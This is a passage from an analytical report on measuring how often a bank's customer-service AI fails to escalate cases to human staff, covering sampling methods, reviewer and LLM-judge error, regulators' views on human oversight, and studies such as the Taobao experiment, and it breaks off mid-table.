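How the bank combines reviewers' judgements also matters. In the image study, pooling up to seven judgements didn't solve the problem when individuals missed more than half of the targets, because those who missed a target outnumbered those who saw it. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%. If one objection is enough to stop a draft, an error gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 22% of the time. But this rule also stops more correct drafts.

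Reviewers also need a shared standard. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test cases from a language-model application and agreed on 50 (83.3%). But the study's kappa of 0.359, a measure of agreement beyond chance, implies that they would have agreed on about 74% by chance alone.

### Should firms rely on checking individual answers?

Some regulators think firms rely too heavily on human review to control AI. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had warned that human oversight of individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They argued that firms must assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process in which they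 use generative AI.

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person in the loop for every action by an AI agent. She was discussing agents that trade and make payments, but a bank whose staff approve chat replies faces a similar problem of scale at 100,000 conversations a month.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from banks and insurers also wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring whole systems and setting limits on their outcomes. They may be right, though firms have a financial reason to prefer less individual review.

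The experiments give the officials considerable support. If a reviewer misses an error that half of careful people would miss, blaming her won't prevent the next one. If responsibility covered the whole process, it would also fall on the manager who set a target of 30 drafts an hour and the team that chose what the review screen shows.

But the FSB still wants people to approve individual actions where the risk justifies it. Its June 2026 draft guidance called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). The final version, published on 15 October, strengthened this. It describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and calls for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports.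 The guidance also makes boards and senior managers responsible for the overall approach, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, also called for risk-based controls and human oversight in October 2026, with senior managers personally responsible for AI systems. Automated checks cannot simply replace the reviewer. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA has warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to identify vulnerable customers without proper testing and safeguards.

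The case for individual review is strongest when one wrong answer can cause a serious loss, such as a message that wrongly rejects a fraud claim. The cost comparison for escalation applies here too, but reviewers prevent only the errors they catch, so review is worth its cost when:

chance of error × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review

Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of those errors, and each review costs £5:

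| Loss from a wrong answer | Average loss prevented per review | Worth £5? |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | £0.30 | No |
| £833 | £5 | Break-even |
| £20,000 | £120 | Yes |

If each error costs £20,000, even a mediocre reviewer saves the bank much more than they cost. But among 10,000 such drafts, 40 wrong answers would still reach customers and cost £800,000. The bank could prevent many of these errors by changing the process. For example, code could block any message that rejects a fraud claim until a disputes specialist has recorded her own decision.

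## How are missed escalations counted?

If the invented bank reviews only the 8,000 cases its AI system escalates each month, it can measure the system's precision but not how many cases the system missed. The system escalated all 6,000 warranted cases in the bank's files, so recall calculated from those files is 6,000 ÷ 6,000, or 100%, even if thousands of other customers needed a person.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to check for cancer only if a man's PSA is above a threshold, so researchers know little about cancer in the men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive results makes a test seem to catch a larger share of cases than it does.

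Researchers often overlook verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had this bias without the researchers recognising it. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Reviewing more escalated cases doesn't help count the missed ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for any filter that selects items for review. Even if the bank labeled all 8,000 escalated cases perfectly, the labels would be the same whether none or all of the other 92,000 conversations warranted escalation, so the bank couldn't determine which is true from the labels alone.

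### Sampling the conversations that stayed with the AI system

The bank therefore has to draw a random sample of the 92,000 conversations and have people judge each sampled conversation against the written policy. Lawyers do the same when software selects documents for them to read in a court case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents among those nobody reviewed. Estimating that proportion from a sample is called an elusion test.

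Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 92,000 conversations that were not escalated and find ten that should have been. The elusion rate in the sample is 1%, which implies 920 missed escalations among the 92,000. With 6,000 warranted escalations caught, estimated recall is 6,000 ÷ 6,920 = 86.7%.

Another random sample might have contained six misses or fifteen. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. The method used here produces a range containing the true rate at least 95% of the time:

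| | Elusion rate | Missed cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.48% | 442 | 93.1% |
| Estimate | 1.00% | 920 | 86.7% |
| Upper limit | 1.83% | 1,685 | 78.1% |

The bank could be missing one warranted escalation in 14 or more than one in five. A sample of 2,400 with 24 misses would narrow the range for recall to 81–91%.

Document reviewers often choose that sample size because a sample of 2,399 estimates any percentage to within two points with 95% confidence, which is a poor reason when the percentage is small. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* calls this an "odd fixation" on the number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for advertising a "margin of error of ±2%" when they only mean a random sample of about 2,400. An error of two points is small when half the documents are relevant, but when the elusion rate is 1%, it represents 1,840 customers, twice the number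 the bank is trying to estimate. A bank should set its target in missed cases or recall instead.

The recall figures also assume that staff recorded correctly whether each of the 8,000 escalations was warranted. If they checked only some, the count of 6,000 warranted escalations is uncertain too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers find 100 relevant sentences in a sample of 500 selected ones, and none in a sample of 300 from the rest. Estimated recall is therefore 100%, but the researchers can say with 95% confidence only that it is at least about 85%.

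Reading 1,000 conversations at 12 minutes each takes 200 hours, nearly a month's work for two reviewers. The invented bank's 15 reviewers have a total of 50 spare hours a month, enough to read 250 conversations if they do no training. The bank could spread the test over four months, provided it doesn't change the model or the policy during that time.

The bank also has to decide how long to wait before counting an escalation as missed. A customer whose conversation ended on Monday may have come back on Tuesday and reached a person, which makes her case a late escalation, not a missed one. Reviewers can tell the two apart if they wait a week and search for later contacts.

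Engineers should use the ten missed cases to improve the routing logic, but the bank then needs a new sample to measure the new version. A version adjusted to catch those ten cases will perform better on the old sample than on next month's customers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the filter was fixed before anyone looked at the labels.

### What if the sample contains no misses?

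Reviewers can find no misses in a sample even when some exist. If the true elusion rate is *r*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* conversations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *r* of about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers find no misses in 300 conversations, the elusion rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 920 cases.

| Conversations read, no misses found | Elusion rate could be as high as | Missed cases | Recall could be as low as |
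|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 4,600 | 57% |
| 149 | 2% | 1,840 | 77% |
| 299 | 1% | 920 | 87% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 460 | 93% |

A manager who reads 60 chats a month and finds nothing wrong can't rule out that the system misses four in ten customers who need a person.

There is little room to improve on a simple random sample, which needs about 300 of the 92,000 conversations to rule out 920 misses with 95% confidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of conversations for any audit that must work wherever the misses are, even one that uses each result to choose the next conversation. To rule out 920 misses with the same confidence, and to do so at least 95% of the time when there are none, the bank would have to read at least 90 conversations on average.

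For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from 20,000 with a mental health chatbot. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, the rate of missed cases was at most 0.5% of all conversations. This reassuring limit still leaves a large uncertainty about the share of at-risk conversations the chatbot misses, because the sample contained only six.

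But only six of the 600 people needed those resources. No misses in six cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%. The study had other evidence, including a wider search with a language model, but the random sample alone is weak evidence of how often the chatbot fails people at risk. A bank that samples from all its conversations, escalated or not, can make the same mistake if it reports only the share of conversations that went wrong.

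### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every missed escalation in the sample, which is unlikely when only one conversation in 100 contains one. If they recognise 80% of missed escalations and raise no false alarms, the ten they found suggest that the sample contained about 12.5. The estimate then rises from 920 to 920 ÷ 0.8 = 1,150, and recall falls from 86.7% to 83.9%. Dividing both limits of the estimate by 0.8 puts recall between 74% and 92%.

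False alarms push the estimate the other way. The general correction comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by noting that the flagged cases consist of true cases that reviewers caught and harmless ones that they flagged by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

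With an observed rate of 1% and a catch rate of 80%, small changes in the false-alarm rate matter a great deal:

| False-alarm rate | Estimated elusion rate | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% | 1,150 |
| 0.5% | 0.63% | 579 |
| 1% | 0% | 0 |

A bank's reviewers might read 1,000 conversations and flag ten as missed escalations. If they wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 100, all ten could be mistakes. The bank can fix this with little work by having a second person check those ten conversations.

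That second check can't reveal misses the first reviewer overlooked, because nobody rereads the other 990, so it would again have verification bias. To estimate the catch rate, the bank has to plant known misses in the sample or have a second person independently read some of the unflagged conversations. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted misses, the estimate could be anywhere from about 1,030 to 1,370 missed cases because of uncertainty in the catch rate alone.

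### Sampling some groups more heavily

In a simple random sample, reviewers read 99 harmless conversations for every miss they find. They can find more by dividing the conversations into groups, called strata, and sampling more heavily where misses are likely. The groups might depend on the subject, the language or how close the conversation came to the escalation threshold. The bank then estimates the misses in each group separately and adds them up:

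missed cases = Σ (conversations in group × misses found in group ÷ conversations read in group)

Suppose 12,000 of the 92,000 conversations mention a payment problem or narrowly failed to trigger an escalation. Reviewers read 600 of those and 400 of the rest:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 12,000 | 600 | 36 | 720 |
| Lower risk | 80,000 | 400 | 1 | 200 |
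| Total | 92,000 | 1,000 | 37 | 920 |

Without weighting, 37 misses in a sample of 1,000 would give an elusion rate of 3.7% and an estimate of about 3,400 missed cases. The weights correct for sampling more heavily where misses were more common.

Reviewers found 37 examples instead of ten in the same reading time, which helps them and the engineers see what is going wrong. This doesn't necessarily make the estimate of the total more reliable, because the single miss in the lower-risk group represents 200 customers, and the true number in that group could be anywhere from about five to 1,100.

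Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add up the limits for each group to get a guaranteed overall limit. At 95% confidence, the upper limit here is about 2,090 missed cases for the stratified sample, compared with about 1,560 for the simple random sample. Adding the limits is cautious. An ordinary standard-error calculation would favour the stratified sample, but it is unreliable when a group contains only one miss. A bank that wants a firm upper limit should read more of the lower-risk conversations, even though most of them will contain no missed escalations.

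Medical researchers can face a similar problem, called verification bias, when only some patients have the definitive test. A standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, uses those patients' results to estimate the results for the rest. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* reports simulations in which such corrections were inadequate when there were few false negatives, the medical equivalent of missed escalations.

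### Complaints and repeat contacts

Complaints cost nothing extra to collect and often describe the failure in detail. But they leave out customers who give up, blame themselves or never learn they had a right to something. A chatbot that fails to recognise complaints will reduce the count further. Complaints may also arrive months late.

Suppose complaints reveal 60 missed escalations at the invented bank in a month. Counting only those misses gives a recall of 6,000 ÷ 6,060 = 99%, compared with about 87% from the random sample. The bank could scale up the 60 using the share of missed escalations in the sample that led to complaints, but the result would be very imprecise. If two of the ten did, the estimated share would be a fifth, but the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Complaints are therefore much better for finding examples of missed escalations than for counting them.

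Repeat contacts catch some of the customers who don't complain, but people come back for many reasons. At the 28.9% repeat rate of T-Tech's referral service, the invented bank's 92,000 conversations would produce about 26,600 repeat contacts. Even if all 920 customers whose cases the bank missed came back, only 3.5% of the repeat contacts would involve a missed escalation. That is still more than three times the rate in a random sample, so it would make sense to sample repeat contacts more heavily.

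Customer ratings are harder to interpret. In the Taobao experiment, ratings fell even for chats that the AI system handled alone. Wang and colleagues think this probably reflected its communication style rather than a failure to solve problems. Ratings can also be high when a problem remains unsolved, as when a customer gives five stars to a confident answer before discovering that nobody opened her dispute.

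### Can a language model do the counting?

A language model can read all 92,000 conversations for much less than reviewers would cost. Recent results look good at first glance, with the best program in *SCOPE*'s escalation test right 95% of the time.

But about half of the decisions in that test were wrong, while at the bank only 1% of the conversations left with the AI system are misses. Suppose a model acting as judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of conversation:

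| | Missed escalations | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 874 | 4,554 | 5,428 |
| **Judge doesn't flag** | 46 | 86,526 | 86,572 |
| **Total** | 920 | 91,080 | 92,000 |

A bank that trusted the judge would report 5,428 missed escalations, almost six times the true number of 920. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true number if the bank knows the judge's error rates exactly. But if the bank assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected estimate is about 1,930 when the real rate is 6%, and below zero when it is 4%. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

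People have to label some conversations to measure an LLM judge's error rates. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked when it is better to use those labels to correct the judge's results and when to estimate the rate being measured from the labels alone. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough for its corrected estimate to beat the one from human labels alone, though the stronger judges came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

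Rare misses are especially hard to count. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half the answers are correct and shrinks as one outcome becomes rare. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, if the true rate is 1%, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of conversation has to be right about 99% of the time. None of the methods in *SCOPE* came close to that accuracy on escalation.

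A safer method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the human estimate and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in all conversations − judge's rate in sample)

The bank chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and setting λ to zero leaves the human estimate unchanged. With the 95% judge, the gain would be modest, with 1,000 human labels giving about the same precision as 1,170 without the judge. Lee and colleagues show that this method can be biased when the human labels come from a different mix of conversations, so the bank should draw the sample from the month it wants to measure.

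The judge is more useful for deciding which conversations people should read. Reviewers who read 500 of the 5,428 flagged conversations would find about 80 misses, compared with about five in 500 chosen at random. They still need to sample the other 86,572, because the judge leaves some misses unflagged and may make the same kinds of mistakes as the model that failed to escalate them.

In *Beyond Simulations*, a language model judge checked each conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed those it flagged. They confirmed 80 sessions involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the chatbot's safety classifier had missed. In an earlier set, clinicians examined 318 sessions that the judge had flagged only once or twice in four runs, and confirmed no failures among them. That helps to justify setting the cut-off above two flags, but the check did not cover sessions the judge never flagged,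 so the random sample of 600 was needed.

Repeating the judgement is sensible because models often give different answers to the same input. In another *SCOPE* task, where models had to identify which parts of a financial dashboard a user meant, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs on 37% of the examples. Two cheaper models that answered smaller questions did so on only 5% to 7%. If a bank's judge varied as much as GPT-5.5 did, its count of missed escalations could change even if its service stayed the same.

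Some misses also depend on things the judge handles badly, such as customer frustration, as Atreya and colleagues found at NatWest. A judge given only the transcript can't detect that a promised callback never happened.

### What does a falling escalation rate mean?

When escalations fall, the AI system may be solving more problems, customers may be having fewer problems, or the system may be missing more cases. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) compares two versions of a conversational assistant in live use. With the new version, the share of responses that transferred a customer to a person at the customer's request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share that offered a transfer fell from 9.56% to 2.49%.

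The actual rate of handoffs to people barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The paper treats this as evidence that the new version wasn't escalating too little. It is some evidence, since a system that had stopped passing on many cases would normally show a bigger drop. But the new version could have handed off more customers with simple questions and fewer with urgent ones, leaving the total about the same. The share of customers who solved their problem without a person rose by 5.1 points, but the interval ran from a fall of two points to a rise of 12, so this result doesn't settle whether the new version escalated too little.

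Suppose escalations at the invented bank fall from 8,000 to 6,000 a month while total conversations stay at 100,000. Starting from 920 missed cases, at least three explanations are possible:

| Invented bank, after the fall | Fewer unneeded escalations | More misses | Fewer customers need a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted and escalated | 6,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Unneeded | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
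| Missed | 920 | 2,420 | 690 |
| Precision | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 87% | 65% | 87% |
| Misses expected in a sample of 1,000 | 10 | 26 | 7 |

Precision distinguishes the left-hand column from the other two, but it is the same in both of those. A bank that looked only at its escalated cases couldn't tell whether its customers were having fewer problems or its system was missing 1,500 more escalations a month. The sample of conversations left with the AI system would probably show which was happening.

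Smaller changes are harder to detect. If reviewers find 10 misses in one month's sample of 1,000 and 20 in the next, the underlying rate may have doubled, but two months with the same rate would differ by that much about one time in ten. The bank would need a larger sample, or several months of results, to tell a real increase from chance.

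## At which steps of the customer journey are escalations missed?

The random sample suggests that the invented bank's AI system escalated 6,000 warranted cases in a month and missed 920. But not all of the 6,000 customers got help. Some transfers fail, some customers leave the queue, and some reach an employee who makes a mistake. Other customers never describe their problem, so a sample of conversations can't show whether they needed a person.

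A bank can find out where it loses people by measuring each journey step separately:

| Step | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Customers who get in, or find help without logging in | Everyone who tries to get help |
| Stating the problem | Customers who manage to describe their problem | Everyone who opens a chat |
| Detection | Warranted cases the system decides to escalate | Warranted cases that customers described |
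| Transfer | Cases that appear in the right team's queue | Cases the system decided to escalate |
| Waiting | Customers still present when a person answers | Cases in the queue |
| Handling | Cases the person handles as the policy requires | Cases a person took up |
| Follow-up | Promised actions completed on time | All promised actions, including the AI system's |

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose 95% of the invented bank's transfers succeed, 90% of customers are still there when someone answers, and staff handle 95% of those cases correctly:

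| Step | Share that gets through | Warranted cases left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem described | | 6,920 | |
| Detection | 86.7% | 6,000 | 920 |
| Transfer | 95% | 5,700 | 300 |
| Waiting | 90% | 5,130 | 570 |
| Handling | 95% | 4,874 | 256 |

The bank properly handles 4,874 of the 6,920 cases that warrant escalation, or about 70%. More than half of the 2,046 failures happen after the AI system has correctly decided to escalate.

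If the bank counts a case as escalated only when it appears in a team's queue, the 300 failed transfers are also missed escalations, and the bank's recall falls from 86.7% to 82.4%.

The multiplication works only if each percentage is calculated only from the warranted cases that got through the previous step. An ordinary queue report would also include the 2,000 unneeded escalations. If 95% of those customers waited for an answer and the overall figure was 90%, then only about 88% of the customers with warranted cases waited.

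The bank can use the same arithmetic to decide what to fix first. If it halved the failures at one step and left the others alone, it would properly handle this many more cases a month:

| Step improved | Extra cases properly handled |
|---|---|
| Detection | 374 |
| Waiting | 271 |
| Transfer | 128 |
| Handling | 128 |

Better detection would help most, though 86 of the 460 extra cases it finds would still fail at a later step. Shortening queues might be the better first project, because the bank already knows which customers are waiting but would have to search 92,000 conversations to find the 460 undetected cases.

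### Customers who never describe their problem

Complaints in the CFPB's 2023 chatbot report show how people get stuck at the first two steps. One person received a debt collection notice for money they said they didn't owe. The phone menu asked for account details and the chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. A mobile chatbot repeatedly asked another customer which account their question was about. A third found a chatbot stuck on its typing screen, with no way to enter a message.

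These complaints date from 2020 and 2022, so they don't show how current systems perform. But a better language model wouldn't have helped the person with no account if the firm still required a login first. The CFPB also stated that its report imposed no legal obligations.

Recent evidence from Britain suggests that access is still a problem. The charity Citizens Advice estimates that digital exclusion affects at least 14 million people in the UK, according to Eastern Eye. About 1.7 million households have no laptop, tablet or desktop computer. Some logins require a second device, and some online forms time out before a slower user has finished.

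According to the charity, a customer can correct a wrong energy bill in less than an hour by submitting a meter reading online, but someone without reliable digital access may wait up to six weeks.

Some firms send callers back to the web form they were trying to avoid, according to the head of Belgium's Consumer Ombudsman Service in The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'*. The country's telecom ombudsman said callers regularly got stuck in an "endless AI loop". Belgium's 28 ombudsman services received more than 117,000 questions and complaints in a year, but that total covers every subject, so it doesn't show how often automated systems caused the problem.

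A bank's login records show failed attempts, but not people who saw the login page and gave up. The bank can ask callers and branch visitors whether they tried online first. It needs a survey that doesn't select people from its own contact records to reach those who gave up altogether.

Chats that end before the customer describes a problem are easier to investigate. Suppose the invented bank has 5,000 such chats in a month and contacts 200 of those customers at random. If 120 reply and six of them had a problem that a person should have handled, the bank would estimate 250 more lost cases (5,000 × 6 ÷ 120). People with unsolved problems may be more likely to reply, so the true number could be lower.

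These early losses reduce the 70% figure. If 5% of customers with warranted cases never got far enough to describe them, and the bank kept 95% of its promises to the customers it handled correctly, about 64% would get everything they were due.

### What customers say about detection

The Lending Standards Board sets voluntary standards for UK lenders. In its *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025), 73% of customers using live chat felt that the firm picked up on signs of financial difficulty, compared with 57% in chatbot interactions. Only 31% felt that a chatbot had addressed signs of vulnerability.

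These percentages depend on what customers noticed, so they don't measure recall. A customer who doesn't think of herself as vulnerable won't report that the chatbot overlooked her vulnerability. People who use live chat may also have different problems from those who use a chatbot. Still, the 16-point gap is a reason to test detection of financial difficulty separately. If the invented bank detected 57% of such cases and did as well as before at every later step, it would properly handle only 46% of them.

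On live chat, too, more than a quarter of customers felt that the firm had missed the signs. So a customer who reaches a person about a late payment may still need that person to recognise that she can't afford her rent.

### Transfer and waiting

A transfer can fail because the receiving team has closed for the day, the case goes to the wrong queue, or the customer doesn't phone when the system tells her to. The bank should count only the first transfer to a team with authority to act as successful. Otherwise it will record three successful transfers when three teams each pass the same customer along.

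Once the case is in the right queue, the main risk is that the customer leaves. Suppose 1% of those still waiting leave every minute:

| Wait | Customers still present | Warranted cases properly handled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 71% |
| 20 minutes | 82% | 64% |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 58% |

An increase of 20 minutes in the wait would undo far more than the bank could gain by halving its transfer failures.

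Staff can handle some cases after the customer leaves, provided the bank keeps the case open when the chat window closes. If she has identified the payment and said that she didn't make it, they can open the dispute and write to her later. If 300 of the 570 customers who left the queue had given enough information for this, and staff handled 95% of those cases correctly, the bank would help another 285 people and raise the overall share of customers it helps from 70% to about 75%.

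Other problems can't be resolved without the customer. One person told the CFPB that they and their mortgage company had spent two weeks trying to reach a representative about a credit report. The automated system confirmed that the report was "unfrozen", but the mortgage company still couldn't obtain it. Keeping the request open would have helped only if someone had called them back.

### When giving up counts as success

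Citizens Advice also found that, among people who tried to deal with essential services without access to a human adviser, 49% reported stress or frustration, 44% had delays in solving their problem, 27% felt powerless, and 14% gave up. Eastern Eye, which credits the Guardian for the story, doesn't give the sample size. The figures probably come from *Behind digital walls*, a report that Citizens Advice's *Our Consumer research* page dates to 22 September 2026.

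The survey covered essential services such as energy, banking and communications, so the 14% is not an abandonment rate for bank chatbots. But a firm that measures containment would count many of these people as successes, because their conversations ended without a human agent taking part.

Failures after detection also raise containment. The invented bank's system tried to escalate 8,000 conversations, which should leave containment at 92%. But 300 transfers failed, and 570 customers left the queue before anyone joined them. If nobody took up those cases later, containment rises to 92.9%. A manager who saw only that figure might think the month had gone well, because it doesn't show that 870 customers failed to reach the person they needed.

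The bank can find some of these failures through repeat contacts, but not those where the customer has given up for good. If 14% of the 920 customers whose cases the system missed gave up, about 129 people would never contact the bank again about their case.

Records would be more accurate if they counted a problem as solved only when the customer says so or the bank's systems show the result, such as a replacement card in the post. If the customer stops replying, the bank should record the outcome as unknown and include the conversation in the random sample.

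### The Taobao experiment

The best evidence on late escalation comes from the Taobao experiment, which the platform's owner, Alibaba, ran from 15 to 31 August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise the AI system while handling other chats themselves. Another 345 handled all their chats without it. Wang and colleagues published the results in May 2026. Their data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment, but only 5.8% were on subjects the AI system could handle.

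The researchers compared how the two groups of workers changed from the earlier fortnight:

| Type of chat | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | −3.2% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Eligible for the AI system | −16.8% | No clear change | −0.41 |
| Handled only by people | −1.8% | No clear change | +0.09 |

The AI system saved time on the chats it was allowed to handle, but customers liked the service less. The evidence for both results is as strong as that from a randomised experiment. The result for repeat contact is less certain. In an analysis that grouped the data by hour instead of by day, repeat contact on eligible chats rose by 2.5 percentage points.

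Workers who supervised the AI system also switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, which may explain the small improvement in those ratings.

### Why late takeovers went badly

Wang and colleagues then examined 7,195 escalations to human workers. An algorithm triggered 5,833 of them, and workers started the other 1,362 before it acted. Service suffered most when the algorithm escalated a chat because the customer was frustrated. Ratings for those chats were 0.928 points lower than for matched chats, and repeat contact was 6 percentage points higher.

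The timing differed with the reason for the takeover:

| | Technical problem | Frustrated customer | Worker stepped in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exchanges before takeover | 35% | 57% | 40% |
| Worker's messages after takeover | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |

The researchers suggest that workers made less effort because they thought an angry customer was hard to win back. But the difference was modest. Workers sent about one fewer message, and a language model rated their replies as similarly empathetic. The unsuccessful conversation with the AI system probably did some of the damage before the worker joined.

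Matching also doesn't remove one weakness in the comparison. The researchers paired each chat with one that started with a similar problem, mood and urgency. But they chose the 954 emotional escalations because those customers became frustrated during the chat, and the customers in the paired chats may not have. Some of the 954 would have lost patience with a human worker too, so the true effect of late takeover is probably smaller than 0.928 points.

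The repeat-contact data support earlier takeover more strongly than the ratings do. Repeat contact differed by 9.2 points between chats where workers stepped in first and the emotional escalations, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. The gap of about 0.4 points in ratings could be due to chance, because the two comparisons included only 446 and 418 rated chats. Workers may also have chosen to step into chats they thought they could save.

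Two more features of the Taobao setting limit what a bank can conclude from the results. Taobao is an online shop, and a late reply about a refund is rarely as serious as one about a fraudulent transfer. Taobao also paid workers by volume for AI-eligible chats, without the quality bonus it paid for other chats. A bank that rewards staff for solving difficult cases might get more effort from them after a late takeover.

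The experiment also didn't measure how often escalations were missed. The AI system finished 3,874 of the matched chats alone, and their ratings were 0.858 points lower than those of comparable human chats, but nobody checked how many of those customers should have reached a person.

Wang and colleagues see a trade-off in staffing. Workers who only supervise AI chats might notice trouble earlier, but they would spend their days with frustrated customers and could lose the skills needed to help them. Workers who also handle their own chats keep those skills but may step in later. A better first measure for a bank would be to escalate as soon as a customer mentions something that needs human review, such as a payment she didn't make, rather than waiting until she is frustrated.

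### Measuring how late an escalation is

To measure delay, the bank needs four times for each case. Suppose a customer reports a suspicious payment:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The customer has said enough to show that a person is needed | 9:02 |
| The system decides to escalate | 9:20 |
| The case appears in the fraud team's queue | 9:21 |
| A person acts | 9:50 |

The total delay is 48 minutes, but the queue report shows only 29. If a second fraudulent payment left the account at 9:15, faster detection might have stopped it, but extra staff in the fraud team couldn't have, because the case hadn't reached them yet.

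The last three times can come from system records, but a reviewer has to supply the first because the system didn't recognise the trigger when the customer described it. The reviewer also has to decide whether the delay did any harm. A wait of 48 minutes may not matter for a disputed subscription, while ten minutes can be too long during a scam.

The bank can then report recall with and without late cases. If 600 of its 6,000 warranted escalations were late, recall would be 86.7% with them included and 78% (5,400 of 6,920 cases) counting only escalations made in time.

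### What the FCA found about monitoring

The FCA published a review of how firms monitor customer outcomes on 27 July 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a blog on financial regulation, the stronger firms often defined good outcomes for each product and journey stage, then linked the main risks of harm to things they could measure. Many others relied on indicators that change only after customers are harmed. They also used thresholds backed by little evidence and often failed to test whether their fixes worked.

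The review covers monitoring in general, and the summary doesn't include the number of firms with each weakness, but its criticism of thresholds still applies to the invented bank. A dashboard might show each step in green at 95% or above. If detection, transfer, waiting and handling were all at exactly 95%, every step would be green even though the bank failed about 19% of customers with warranted cases. To handle 90% of those cases properly, the bank would need about 97.4% at each step.

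The FCA's examples also show why a firm should check the results for customers after changing a service. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) describes one firm from the review that changed its live chat, but its advisers still passed customers between them and didn't always solve complex problems the first time. Another firm used AI to recognise keywords in its in-app chat, sent possibly vulnerable customers to the right team sooner, and cut response times. Stevens thinks the FCA probably meant older keyword or routing technology, not generative AI.

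### Testing the whole journey with mystery shoppers

Stevens works for Money and Mental Health, a UK charity that tests firms' services with mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and record what happens at each step. She gives an example from a bank she doesn't name. The shopper told the bank's chatbot that she was struggling with her mental health and that it was affecting her spending. The chatbot detected this and passed her to a member of staff within about a minute.

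The adviser asked questions and suggested a specialist team. When the shopper said she wasn't comfortable on the phone, the adviser transferred the chat to that team instead of asking her to call. She didn't have to repeat her story. The specialist first checked the immediate risk of financial harm, then discussed ways to manage her spending and where she could get mental health support.

If the adviser had insisted on a phone call, the bank might have lost the customer at the transfer despite detecting the case correctly, and a test of the chatbot alone would still have recorded a success.

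This was one visit, and the account comes from the charity that runs the programme, which had worked with the bank for years. The shopper also disclosed her mental health problem directly, which makes detection easier. A chatbot that recognised only half of such disclosures would pass a single test half the time, so the bank would need many tests to measure how often it recognises them.

The bank could use different mystery shoppers to test different steps. One might have no account, another might mention a bounced rent payment without asking for help, and a third might leave the queue to see whether anyone follows up. Staff shouldn't know which customers are shoppers, and the bank should repeat the tests after every fix. If an adviser promises to call back, the shopper needs to continue the test after the chat ends to check whether the call comes on the promised day.

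## How do missed escalations differ between languages?

The invented bank's recall of 86.7% is an average over all its customers, and an average can hide much worse service for some of them. Suppose the bank's AI system answers in English and Spanish, and 920 of the 6,920 cases that warrant escalation are in Spanish:

| | English | Spanish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted cases | 6,000 | 920 | 6,920 |
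| Escalated | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
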